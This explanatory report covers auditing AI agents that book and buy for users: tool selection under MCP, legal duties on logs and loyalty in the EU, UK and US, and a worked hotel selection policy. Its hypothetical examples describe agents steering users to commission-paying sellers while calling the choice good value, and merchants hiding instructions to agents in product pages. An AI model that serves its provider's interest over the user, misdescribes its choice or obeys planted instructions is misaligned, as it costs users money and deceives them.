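# Logging and auditing the tool and counterparty choices of AI agents that act for users

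## How an agent chooses, and what an audit has to establish

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a system that takes actions, such as buying goods or calling other software, to carry out a user's instruction. It usually runs on a large language model, as a chatbot does, but it can also search, compare, fill in forms and pay rather than only reply with text. Since early 2025, Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have all built agents into browsers and apps (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026, *Designing Loyalty*). Companies still limit what most consumer agents can do on their own. In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority described narrow applications in *Agentic AI and consumers*, including early shopping agents that search, compare and start simple actions once the user confirms.

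Someone who has an agent book a hotel may see only one hotel and a confirmation number, without the other hotels she would have seen if she had booked it herself. Logging and auditing are ways to recover that missing information. A log records what the agent received and did, and an audit uses the log and tests of the agent to check a claim about how the agent chooses.

In this report, the provider is the company that offers the agent to users, and the developer is the company that trained the underlying model (often the same company). A counterparty is a seller, service or other agent that the agent deals with for the user. A tool is software that the agent can call, such as a hotel search service or a payment interface. The candidate set is everything the agent received before it chose, including the options it rejected.

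### One booking, stage by stage

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for the nights of 12 and 13 November, near the conference centre, for at most €180 a night, with free cancellation.

The agent first has to turn that sentence into something it can search for. The dates are clear, and so is the price, except that the user has not said whether €180 includes the city tax. The agent must also decide what distance counts as "near". Human agents often have to fill in details like this, and the law lets them use some judgment. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an employer who asks for a document to go by overnight mail but names no carrier. Choosing the carrier falls within the agent's implied authority, which covers whatever the agent can reasonably understand the task to need. In the hotel booking, the user influences how the agent interprets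 the request through her wording, the developer through training, and the provider through standing instructions given to the model before the user types anything. For example, far more hotels qualify if the provider defines "near" as within five kilometres rather than one.

Next the agent picks a search tool, which determines the hotels it will see. The provider decides which tools are available, and the model chooses among them by reading descriptions that the tools' publishers wrote.

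The tool then returns a handful of hotels. If a marketplace (a site that lists many sellers) runs the tool, the marketplace decides which listings to send, in what order and with which details. The hotels supply the prices, photographs and descriptions. The agent cannot choose a hotel that the tool leaves out, and a later check of the agent's ranking will not reveal the omission, because the hotel was never in the candidate set. In its case study of a shopping agent, the Competition and Markets Authority lists the risk that the agent may have access only to certain data, or carry out only limited searches, without the consumer knowing.

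Filtering removes the hotels that break the user's limits, but the result depends on the sellers' data. A listing that omits a compulsory fee can pass a €180 limit when the real price is €195. The provider can also add its own filters, for instance by dropping hotels that do not accept its payment system.

The agent has the most discretion when it ranks the remaining hotels. All of them meet the user's stated limits, at least on paper, so the ranking depends on other factors, such as price, distance, review scores, the wording of a listing, or a commission that gives the provider a reason to favour one hotel. The provider may write down how much each factor counts. If it does not, the model weighs them according to tendencies it acquired in training, and sellers can try to write listings that appeal to those tendencies.

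Selection is the step where the agent chooses one hotel. A conventional booking site ranks and selects in separate pieces of code. A language model can read the whole list and output a name, combining filtering, ranking and selection in a single step that leaves no intermediate list. An auditor can see the stages separately only if the provider built the agent to write them out.

Some agents pause for approval before each action, and others complete the whole task unsupervised. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that where an agent falls between the two is a design choice. It matters whether the developer, the provider or the user makes that choice. The provider also decides what the approval screen shows, for instance one hotel or three.

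Finally, the agent pays by calling a payment tool with an amount and a payee. The seller can still influence this step by changing the price or terms between search and checkout. The provider can also influence it, because it chooses which payment tools the agent can use.

### How a model picks a tool

Agents reach most outside software through shared conventions. One of the two most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024 and the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now manages. The project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released its current version in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

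The protocol connects a client, which is part of the application that runs the model, to servers that offer tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes three steps: discovery, selection and invocation. During discovery, the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally lists the parameters the tool accepts. For example, a hotel tool might be named `search_hotels` and take a city, two dates and a maximum price. During selection, the model reads these definitions together with the user's request, then names a tool and gives values for its parameters. During invocation, the client sends the name and values in a `tools/call` request, the server runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model.

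The model never sees the code behind the tool. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) writes the selection step as a function:

$$f_{\text{select}}: Q \times 2^{\mathcal{M}} \to \mathcal{T} \cup \{\bot\}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of possible user requests, and $2^{\mathcal{M}}$ is the collection of all possible sets of tool metadata (the visible names, descriptions and parameters). $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools, and $\bot$ means choosing none of them. The function takes one request and one set of metadata and returns one tool or none. It doesn't take into account who owns the tool, how good its hotel listings are or whom it pays, unless somebody has written that into the metadata.

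This gives the publisher of a tool a good deal of influence, some of it through details few people would check. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, surveyed metadata for 367,174 MCP tools and found many that do the same job under the same name with different parameters. The 169 tools named `send_email`, for example, use 78 distinct sets of parameters. They then offered five language models pairs of email tools that differed in one detail. When one tool's recipient field was named `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose that tool in only 1 to 10 per cent of trials, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if they had no preference. The name `receiver` had a much smaller effect (35 to 51 per cent). Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` looks like a field for an account number rather than an email address. In another comparison,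 the task included sending a copy to a second person, which only one of the tools could do, and all five models picked that tool even when it was listed second.

The models use the parameters to judge whether a tool fits the request, which is sensible. But the parameters can also affect which tool they choose when two would do the job equally well. A hotel marketplace could lose bookings because of how an engineer named a field, or gain them because a competitor's engineer was careless, and the user would not see this happen.

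The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most of this to the companies that use it. It covers the exchange of information and does not dictate how applications use their models. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that neither MCP nor its counterparts for communication between agents create any obligation of loyalty to the user. MCP recommends that applications keep a human in the loop who can refuse a tool call, and that they show the user the inputs before the call goes out. It also recommends that clients log tool usage for audits. Because logging is only recommended, an auditor cannot assume that the log exists. A bare list of the calls an agent made would also omit the tools it passed over.

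A server can also pause a call to ask the user something, such as whether to go ahead at a given price. The server returns a request for more input, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. This is useful for booking a hotel, but the wording of the question can come from the marketplace's or the seller's side of the transaction.

### Three questions about one purchase

After the agent has paid, people may want to know whether the user had permitted the purchase, whether the choice followed the provider's selection policy, and whether it served the user. A selection policy is a set of written, versioned rules for which options are eligible and how to choose among them. The three questions are easy to mistake for one because the answer to all of them is yes for an ordinary good purchase.

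A purchase can be within the user's permission and still break a selection policy and fail the user. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The user permitted this, since $450 is under the limit. But the purchase would break a policy, not in the original example, that the agent must buy the cheapest offer that meets the user's limits. It also fails the user, who paid $25 more for nothing and may never find out that the lower offer existed.

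A different policy can change whether the agent complied without changing whether the user got a good deal. If the policy is to prefer partner sellers whenever their price is within the user's limit, the $450 purchase complies, but the user is still $25 worse off. The provider could truthfully say that its agent always complied with its policy. If the policy instead excludes sellers without a refund record, and the $425 seller has none, an agent that buys a good item there has broken the policy but saved the user money.

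Checking each answer takes different evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) distinguishes the claim that a person approves every external transmission from the claim that an agent follows policy P. Checking the approval claim requires a record of a permission that covers the particular action. Checking the policy claim also requires the text and version of the policy in force at the time.

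The idea that an agent should serve the user as well as stay within her limits has a long history in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. The agent owes the person who delegates, called the principal, a duty of loyalty, which requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything done within the relationship. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000, bills the principal $10,000 and keeps the difference. The agent breaches the duty of loyalty even though the spending stays within the authorised amount.

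A higher price does not prove disloyalty. In their overnight-mail case, the principal allows up to $100 and wants delivery by 10 a.m. One carrier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. Given recent problems with the post, an agent who picks the $95 carrier has probably acted reasonably, because the extra $20 bought the principal some reliability. In the $450 purchase, the extra $25 went to a seller that had a deal with the agent's company. An auditor who compares only prices cannot tell these cases apart. The audit must also check what else the user wanted and whether the provider had a conflict of interest, meaning a payment, ownership link or other interest that gave it a reason to favour the chosen option.

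None of this makes software an agent in the legal sense. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to find that existing common law imposes a duty of loyalty on the companies behind AI agents, and they want legislation or regulation to impose one. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) treats agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which software engineers can work towards by their own methods. An auditor can likewise use loyalty as a test of the outcome without first settling who owes a duty to whom. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) lists loyalty, discretionary authority and information asymmetry as problems that AI agents share with human ones. Information asymmetry makes records necessary, because the user never saw the list of hotels that the agent received.

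### Why a chat history and a receipt fall short

After the Lisbon booking, the user has two documents. The chat history contains her request, the agent's messages and perhaps her "yes". The receipt lists the hotel, the dates and the amount, say €172 a night.

The €172 hotel may have been the cheapest that met her limits. Alternatively, the search tool may also have returned a €149 hotel that was closer to the conference centre and had better reviews, while the €172 hotel pays the provider a commission. The agent followed a policy of booking the cheapest eligible hotel, and got the user a good deal, only in the first case. The receipt is the same in both cases. The chat can be the same too, even if the agent describes its pick as good value, because the model that made the choice also wrote that description. Such records cannot show whether the agent followed the policy or whether the user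 got a good deal. Her approval cannot show this either, because she was approving only the hotel on the screen.

The two documents are better evidence of permission, since they at least show an amount under €180 and a user who agreed, but Zhao and colleagues urge caution even here. In their hypothetical case, a firm's document agent emails an attachment to an outside address after a confirmation in its chat interface, but the server that issues permissions has no record of a permission covering the email. The chat log then shows little more than that the interface recorded a confirmation under the user's account.

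The provider's published policy and settings are not enough either. As Zhao and colleagues note, a configuration can show what an agent could do, but the record of a run is needed to establish what it did. To tell the two Lisbon bookings apart, an auditor needs the list of hotels as the search tool returned it, the version of the policy that applied that day, and the terms of any deal between the provider and the hotel.

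## What the law requires and what is proposed

The provider of an ordinary shopping agent has few legal reasons to keep the records that an auditor of the Lisbon booking would need. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on logs, but only for high-risk systems, and its list of high-risk uses does not include hotel booking. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act and US Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, both from 2026, would regulate shopping agents directly, but neither is law.

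### Logs under the AI Act

The AI Act divides logging duties between the provider, the company that puts a system on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it professionally. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must help people recognise when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and help them monitor the system in use.

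Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law sets a different period. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer. Authorities can demand the logs from the provider, but these articles give the user no right to see them. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

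Six months is a short time to keep the log of a hotel booking. Someone who books in April for a stay in November may have no reason to complain until she arrives, and by then the company could lawfully have deleted the log. Article 12 also leaves the log's content mostly open, listing specific items only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces). A log that shows a search, a chosen hotel and a payment might satisfy Article 12 without naming any hotel the agent rejected.

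An ordinary shopping agent is not high-risk under the EU AI Act. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III. That annex covers uses such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not consumer shopping. Spending a user's money does not in itself make an agent high-risk. An agent that a company uses to filter job applicants would be high-risk, because Annex III covers recruitment.

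Even for high-risk systems, the logging duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### Duties that already apply

Some existing EU laws require online businesses to explain their rankings. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires businesses that let consumers search for products from different sellers to explain the main parameters behind the ranking and how much each one matters. The explanation must be easy to reach from the results page. These businesses must also label results that a seller has paid to place higher. The Consumer Rights Directive has a similar rule for online marketplaces. Article 27 of the Digital Services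 Act requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions.

Legislators wrote these rules for a person looking at a page of results. When an agent searches a marketplace, the user may never see that page, and it is arguable whether the agent's provider is offering her a "search" at all. The explanation of the ranking is also the same for every user. It might state that price, distance and commission all affect the ranking, but she cannot learn from it whether a €149 hotel was on the list on the day she booked.

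Regulators have used general consumer law against companies that steer users without telling them. In 2019 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) got six hotel booking sites, including Booking.com and Expedia, to commit to telling users when commission affects a hotel's place in the results. The CMA can now also fine companies directly, up to 10 per cent of their global turnover, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

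In March 2026, the CMA published a guide for businesses that deploy agents, alongside its research paper on agents and consumers. The law firm Bristows notes that neither document gives a set definition of agentic AI. The guide has no statutory force, but another law firm, Cripps, reads it as a clear sign of how the CMA would enforce the law. Cripps says the CMA expects businesses to monitor performance, test outputs, step in when a system behaves unlawfully and fix problems promptly, and that it will not accept autonomy or technical complexity as an excuse. A business could hardly do all this without keeping records, though Cripps doesn't mention any particular log or retention period.

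Data protection law may help a user find out which hotels were rejected. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in both its EU and UK versions, people can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. The list of hotels that a tool returned for one user's request might count, although the provider could argue that the list describes hotels, not her. The right covers only data that the company still has. The GDPR also requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need, so a provider must be able to justify keeping a detailed log. According to KPMG, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says that an agent's design affects how people can exercise their rights.

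### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The Commission's proposal, published on 11 November 2026, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies in every member state without separate national laws. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Once they agree on a text and it enters into force, companies would have 12 months before the rules apply.

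The rules on agents are in Articles 26 and 27. According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, they concern "automated systems", meaning software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without needing a human to intervene. An agent still meets this definition if the user approves every purchase. The Czech trade magazine CIO Trends reports Bristows' view that simple shopping tools with fixed rules could meet it too.

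Article 26 binds any trader that makes such a system available to consumers, including a retailer with its own shopping assistant. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that location does not matter if the trader targets EU consumers. Article 26 does not cover financial services, so it might not apply to travel insurance that an agent added to the Lisbon booking.

When a consumer first uses the agent, she would have to choose whether to confirm every contract it proposes, confirm only contracts that meet criteria she sets (a maximum price, for example), or let it conclude contracts without confirmation. She could change this setting at any time. The trader would have to confirm her choice on a durable medium, meaning a form she can keep and consult later, such as an email. Before asking her to approve a contract, the agent would have to give her the key facts about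 it, including the price and the seller's identity.

Article 26(4)(b) adds a rule for conflicts of interest that overrides the chosen setting. If the provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has any conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. If the Lisbon user has let her agent book without asking her, it could book a €172 hotel that pays the provider nothing. If the hotel pays a commission, the agent would have to tell her and wait for her answer. The rule aims to keep agents from becoming "double agents", according to Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whom CIO Trends cites. The Commission's impact assessment draws on his work.

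Lawyers already disagree about how far the rule extends. William Fry assumes that an agent funded by commissions, affiliate fees or sponsored placements would have to stop each time. CIO Trends reports that Bristows considers it unsettled whether a commission due only after a completed sale is a payment "for proposing" the contract. The broader wording on conflicts of interest could cover such a commission anyway. A retailer also always has an interest in selling its own goods. William Fry points out that, on one reading, a retailer's own assistant could therefore never buy from the retailer's catalogue without asking.

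It is less clear whether the proposal requires a log of choices. William Fry and CIO Trends describe the agent provisions in some detail and mention no such duty, though their summaries may have left it out. techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act*, a briefing by the UK technology trade association, describes a requirement that automated systems outline their actions to consumers. That outline could contain little more than the information the agent gives before a purchase, and it need not include the hotels the agent passed over.

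The proposal would still produce useful records. The durable confirmation shows which setting the user chose, and a provider has a reason to keep her approval of a conflicted booking as proof. The provider would also need an up-to-date list of its commercial deals so that its agent could detect when to stop. These records would help an auditor establish whether the user permitted the purchase and whether the provider had a conflict, but they would not show whether a better hotel was available.

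Article 27 covers sales in which both sides use automated systems, such as a user's agent dealing with a hotel's sales agent. The seller could supply the legally required information in machine-readable form and would no longer need the usual button that commits the buyer to pay. The consumer would get a readable confirmation afterwards. Machine-readable terms are easy to store, which would help with logging at least the chosen offer.

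### How European authorities could get evidence

Article 34 would let courts and authorities order a company to disclose evidence about how an online practice works, subject to protection for trade secrets. Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the scope as the design and operation of the practice and its effect on consumer behaviour. That is broad enough to cover the provider's selection policy and its deals with hotels. It could also cover the candidate set, but the provider could disclose that list only if it had been stored.

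A companion proposal would give the Commission its own investigative powers. National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package* lists requests for information, interviews, test purchases and on-site inspections, during which officials could demand explanations of IT systems and algorithms. Test purchases matter most where a provider keeps poor logs, because investigators can watch the agent choose under conditions they control. The Commission could use these powers only against larger companies, and only for infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states that together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population.

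In such cases it could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. When national authorities handle coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4 per cent of turnover in the countries concerned. Any breach of the new digital chapter, which includes Article 26, would count as an unfair practice in itself, so an authority would not need to show separately that the conduct distorted anyone's decision. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) notes that consumers and competitors could also bring their own claims.

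William Fry identifies two gaps that affect an audit. National law would still decide who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction. The ban on manipulative interfaces refers to consumers, so it may not cover a merchant that hides instructions to the agent in a product page. If the Lisbon hotel had won the booking with hidden instructions, the provider might have had no conflict to disclose, and the user might still have got a worse hotel.

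### The AI AGENT Act draft

Warner's published text is a draft. Its opening page is labeled "Discussion Draft", the spaces for the bill number and the committee are blank, and one deadline, of 14 calendar days, is still in square brackets. The opening page also has the standard line "Mr. Warner introduced the following bill", but this is not evidence that he formally introduced it in the Senate.

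*AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would regulate custodial user agents, which are software agents that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform for her in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A large platform is one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The draft would therefore cover an agent that books through a big marketplace but not one that deals only with a small hotel's website. A provider could argue that its secretive agent is not "transparent", so it falls outside the definition and owes none of the duties. The agent would then also lose the right of access that the draft gives to agents.

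That right could change which options an agent can choose from, because large platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The European proposal has no equivalent. When a marketplace shuts out an agent, it also removes the hotels it lists from the agent's candidate set. Access is already in dispute in the US. According to William Fry, in the summer of 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. The court held, on the record before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems.

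In return for access, the agent would owe its user several duties. It must not manage her affairs in a way that benefits the agent to her detriment, causes her reasonably foreseeable harm, or conflicts with her directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and must not use her data for advertising or any other secondary commercial purpose. Senator Warner's office calls these "fiduciary-like" obligations in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, whom the law requires to put another person's interests first.

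The draft requires an agent to maintain "real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and give them to the user on request. It sets no minimum retention period, and it exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete. This exemption protects users' privacy, but they could delete the evidence of a bad purchase before they have any reason to suspect a problem.

"Actions taken" probably covers the hotel search and the payment. It probably does not cover the search results or the passing over of a €149 hotel, since neither is really an action. On a narrow reading, a provider could comply with a log that shows only a search, a booking and a payment of €172. That log would not be enough to check compliance with the duty not to benefit at the user's expense, because nobody can tell whether the booking was to her detriment without knowing which other hotels were available. The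 Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could close the gap when it writes the detailed regulations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would also have to identify or develop standards for auditable records, but the draft again refers only to records of actions taken.

Under the draft, an agent may transfer its authority to another company's system only with the user's express, specific and revocable authorisation, and the new agent then owes the user the same duties. If the Lisbon agent passed the whole booking to a marketplace's agent, the marketplace's agent would also have to keep records. An ordinary call to a search tool probably transfers no authority, so the tool's operator would have no such duty.

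Under Warner's draft, providers could not avoid these duties through their terms of service or by getting the user's consent. Inconsistent terms would not count when deciding what a user could reasonably expect. Providers may still charge users a fee. Warner's office says that affiliate links (links that earn the provider money when a user buys) could also be acceptable as long as the agent has not put its own interests above the consumer's, but this exception appears in the explanatory document, not in the draft itself.

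### Registration and certification

A provider would have to register with the FTC before its agent could use a platform's interface. The FTC may let it register by self-attestation, in which the provider declares that it meets the terms. The FTC or a recognised certification body would then evaluate the registration within 180 days. The text does not clearly require this evaluation to be finished before the agent gets access, so an agent might operate for months based only on its provider's own statement.

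Certification bodies would publish standards at least as strict as the duties in the draft, and check periodically that agents meet them. A certificate in good standing would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC or another challenger would have to produce evidence of non-compliance. The FTC could not recognise a certifier if a single agent provider or large platform owned it, controlled it or supplied most of its revenue. But a certifier that earned a fifth of its income from each of five agent providers would pass this test and, like other paid auditors, would still have a reason to keep its clients happy.

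The FTC could remove a provider from the register for violating the duties. It could also treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice under its existing powers and count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine. Counting this way could matter more than any single penalty for a provider that has steered a million bookings. Users, platforms and agents could file complaints, but users would find this hard if their records omitted the offers they never saw.

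### Disclosure, confirmation or loyalty

Existing ranking rules rely on disclosure. The Commission's proposal would also require the user to give a new confirmation for each offer that involves a conflict of interest. Warner's draft would impose a duty of loyalty that the user cannot waive. If the Lisbon agent picked the €172 hotel because it pays a commission, and passed over the better one at €149, the provider could satisfy the Commission's conflict rule by disclosing the commission and getting the user to confirm, but under Warner's draft the user's confirmation would not excuse the choice.

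The European rule seems weaker than a duty of loyalty, though William Fry calls it one "written as a product specification". Agency law allows a principal to consent to a conflict of interest only if the consent is informed. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, an agent who seeks consent must disclose all the material facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. The availability of a better hotel for €23 less is surely one of those facts, and a notice that the provider earns a commission on the €172 hotel omits it.

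Genasci Smith and colleagues, in their Stanford brief on loyalty, argue against relying on disclosure. The Lisbon booking shows why a notice is weak protection for someone who has delegated a task. To use it, she would have to search for hotels herself, which is the work she gave the agent. If most bookings carry a commission, she will see the notice constantly and may stop reading it. The provider can go on favouring the hotels that pay. Similarly, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission's proposal as a whole leaves too much responsibility with users.

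An authority can check compliance with a confirmation rule without deciding which hotel was best for the user. It needs to establish only whether a payment existed, whether the agent disclosed it and whether the user confirmed. The rule also gives providers a commercial reason to avoid conflicts of interest, because an agent funded by subscriptions could complete a booking alone, while one funded by commissions would keep interrupting its user. The strength of this incentive depends on whether users find the interruptions annoying enough to pay for an agent without them.

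Loyalty is much harder to verify, and critics can fairly object that nobody yet knows how to certify it. As the overnight-mail case showed, a more expensive option can be the loyal choice if it serves something else the user wants. A certifier would need a measure of "detriment" that works across hotels, groceries and phone contracts, but Warner's draft leaves certifiers to write their own standards. A lax standard would do harm because a certificate issued under it would count in the provider's favour in a dispute.

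This is a good reason to distrust early certificates, but a weaker reason to reject the duty itself. An authority can find that one purchase was disloyal without proving whether the agent is loyal in general. For the item on sale at $450 and $425, the two prices and the provider's deal with the more expensive seller would make a strong case, unless the provider could show some other benefit to the user. Brokers already have a comparable duty, called best execution, to seek the best available terms for their clients. Enforcement would depend on someone having kept a record of the $425 offer.

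The two approaches could also work together. When an agent asks the user to confirm a conflicted hotel, it could show her the best eligible hotel that pays no commission. She would then know roughly what the conflict might cost her, and the provider would have to record at least one option the agent did not propose. Warner's draft does not require this, and neither William Fry nor CIO Trends describes such a requirement in the Commission's proposal.

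### The duties compared

| Duty | Who must comply | What they must record or disclose, and to whom | Retention period | Sanction | Status | Does it reach rejected options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs, for authorities on request | At least six months | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Adopted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No for ordinary shopping agents; not expressly for high-risk ones |
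| EU consumer rules on ranking | Businesses offering search across sellers; online marketplaces | Main ranking parameters and paid placement, to consumers | None set | National penalties | In force | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms | Main parameters of recommender systems, to users | None set | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | In force | No |
| GDPR right of access (EU and UK) | Companies holding personal data | Personal data they still hold, to the person concerned | No longer than needed | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover or a fixed sum (€20 million in the EU, £17.5 million in the UK), whichever is higher | In force | Possibly, if the list exists and counts as her data |
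| UK consumer law and CMA guide | Businesses dealing with consumers | Guide expects monitoring and testing; no specific log identified | None identified | Up to 10% of global turnover for breaking the law | Law in force; guide not statutory | No express duty identified |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | Traders offering agents to consumers | Autonomy setting, key contract facts and conflicts, to the consumer | None identified | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover in Commission cases | Proposal | No such duty identified |
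| Digital Fairness Act, Article 34 | Companies facing a disclosure order | Evidence on how a practice works, to a court or authority | None identified | None identified for this article | Proposal | Possibly, if the records exist |
| AI AGENT Act, records | Agents dealing with large platforms, and their providers | "Actions taken", to the user on request | None set; user may order deletion | FTC penalties; removal from the register | Discussion draft | Unclear |
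| AI AGENT Act, loyalty | Agents dealing with large platforms, and their providers | No separate disclosure; the agent must not benefit to the user's detriment | Not applicable | FTC penalties; removal from the register | Discussion draft | Indirectly: proof of detriment may depend on them |

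## Writing a selection policy that can be checked

EU consumer law already makes some businesses disclose the main factors behind a ranking. An auditor who wants to check a single booking needs more than a list of factors. The rules have to be precise enough that two people who apply them to the same hotels will pick the same one. Such a policy can still be short. Suppose the provider of the Lisbon agent has three rules:

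- A hotel is eligible if it has a guest rating of 4.0 or more out of 5 and the booking is refundable.
- The agent takes the cheapest eligible hotel, unless another eligible hotel costs at most 3 per cent more and has a rating at least 0.3 higher.
- If the chosen hotel pays the provider a commission, the agent needs the user's confirmation before it books.

The search tool returns five hotels, all near the conference centre and below the user's limit of €180 a night.

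| Hotel | Price per night | Rating | Refundable | Pays commission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €142 | 4.3 | Yes | No | Cheapest eligible hotel |
| B | €138 | 4.1 | No | No | Not eligible |
| C | €145 | 4.6 | Yes | Yes | Wins, but needs confirmation |
| D | €151 | 4.7 | Yes | No | Eligible, but too expensive to replace A |
| E | €140 | 3.8 | Yes | No | Not eligible |

B and E have the lowest prices, but B gives no refund and E's rating is too low. That leaves A as the cheapest eligible hotel. Adding 3 per cent to A's price of €142 gives a ceiling of €146.26. C costs less than the ceiling and its rating is exactly 0.3 higher than A's, so it ranks above A. D has the best rating, but it costs €4.74 more than the ceiling. The agent should therefore propose C, tell the user about the commission and wait for her answer. If she agrees, she will pay €6 more over the two nights than she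 would at A.

The choice can also be written as a formula. Let $p_h$ be the price of hotel $h$, $r_h$ its rating, and $m$ the cheapest eligible hotel. The set of eligible hotels, $E$, and the set of possible upgrades, $U$, are then:

$$E = \{h : r_h \ge 4.0 \text{ and } h \text{ is refundable}\}$$

$$U = \{h \in E : p_h \le 1.03\,p_m \text{ and } r_h \ge r_m + 0.3\}$$

The agent picks $m$ if $U$ is empty, and otherwise picks the hotel in $U$. In this case $E$ contains A, C and D, $m$ is A, and $U$ contains only C.

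### The parts of a policy

The formula shows a gap in the three rules. If D cost €146, $U$ would contain both C and D, and the policy would not specify which one to book.

The words "3 per cent more" are also ambiguous. Suppose the list had a sixth hotel at €149 with a rating of 4.9. The formula excludes it because it costs more than €146.26. But its price is within 3 per cent of C's, and its rating is 0.3 higher than C's. An agent that repeated the comparison from each new winner would move from A to C and then to the sixth hotel, and the user would pay nearly 5 per cent more than at A.

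A complete policy has to settle these points and a few others.

| Part | Rule for the Lisbon booking |
|---|---|
| Hard limits | The user's dates, at most €180 a night, free cancellation, near the conference centre |
| Eligible options | Rating of 4.0 or more, and refundable |
| Ranking rule | The cheapest eligible hotel, unless another costs at most 3% more than that hotel and has a rating at least 0.3 higher |
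| Ties | If several hotels qualify as upgrades, the cheapest of them; at equal prices, the higher rating, then the shorter walk |
| Conflicts | A hotel that pays commission needs the user's confirmation; if she refuses, the agent applies the policy again without that hotel |
| Exceptions | A user's instruction replaces only the rule it concerns; if no hotel qualifies, the agent asks her what to change |
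| Version | A number, and the date and time when the version takes effect |
| Owner | A named person or committee that approves every change |

Hard limits come from the user, so only she can relax them. If the Digital Fairness Act passes, the criteria a consumer sets for automatic purchases would belong in this row. Eligibility rules come from the provider, which can change them by issuing a new version.

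The tie rule should not depend on the order in which the search tool listed the hotels. The marketplace controls that order, so the marketplace could decide which hotel wins a tie.

The conflict rule has to cover what happens when the user refuses a hotel. If the user turns C down, the agent applies the policy to the remaining hotels and gets A, because D is still above the ceiling. Without this rule, the agent could respond to each refusal by proposing another hotel that pays a commission.

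A policy needs an owner most when it changes. Without one, an engineer might edit a settings file and nobody could later explain why a figure rose from 3 to 5 per cent.

### Rules that a program can test

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "structural policies" for rules that a machine can check against a record, such as a rule that a certain tool needs the user's prior approval. It also proves that if a rule depends on a field that the record always omits, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent complied, however many events were logged. A policy should therefore name the data that each rule needs and where that data comes from.

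"Refundable" needs a definition because hotels' terms differ. One hotel may refund everything until 48 hours before arrival, another may keep the price of the first night, and a third may offer only a credit note. Once the provider has chosen a definition, a program can check bookings against it. "Near" can be made testable in the same way, for instance by defining it as a walk of at most one kilometre according to a named mapping service.

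"Good value" is different, because no field in a hotel listing records it. One sensible person might prefer A because it is cheaper, while another might prefer D because a much better hotel seems worth an extra €9 a night. Both could defend their choice under a policy to pick the best-value hotel, so an auditor could rarely find a breach.

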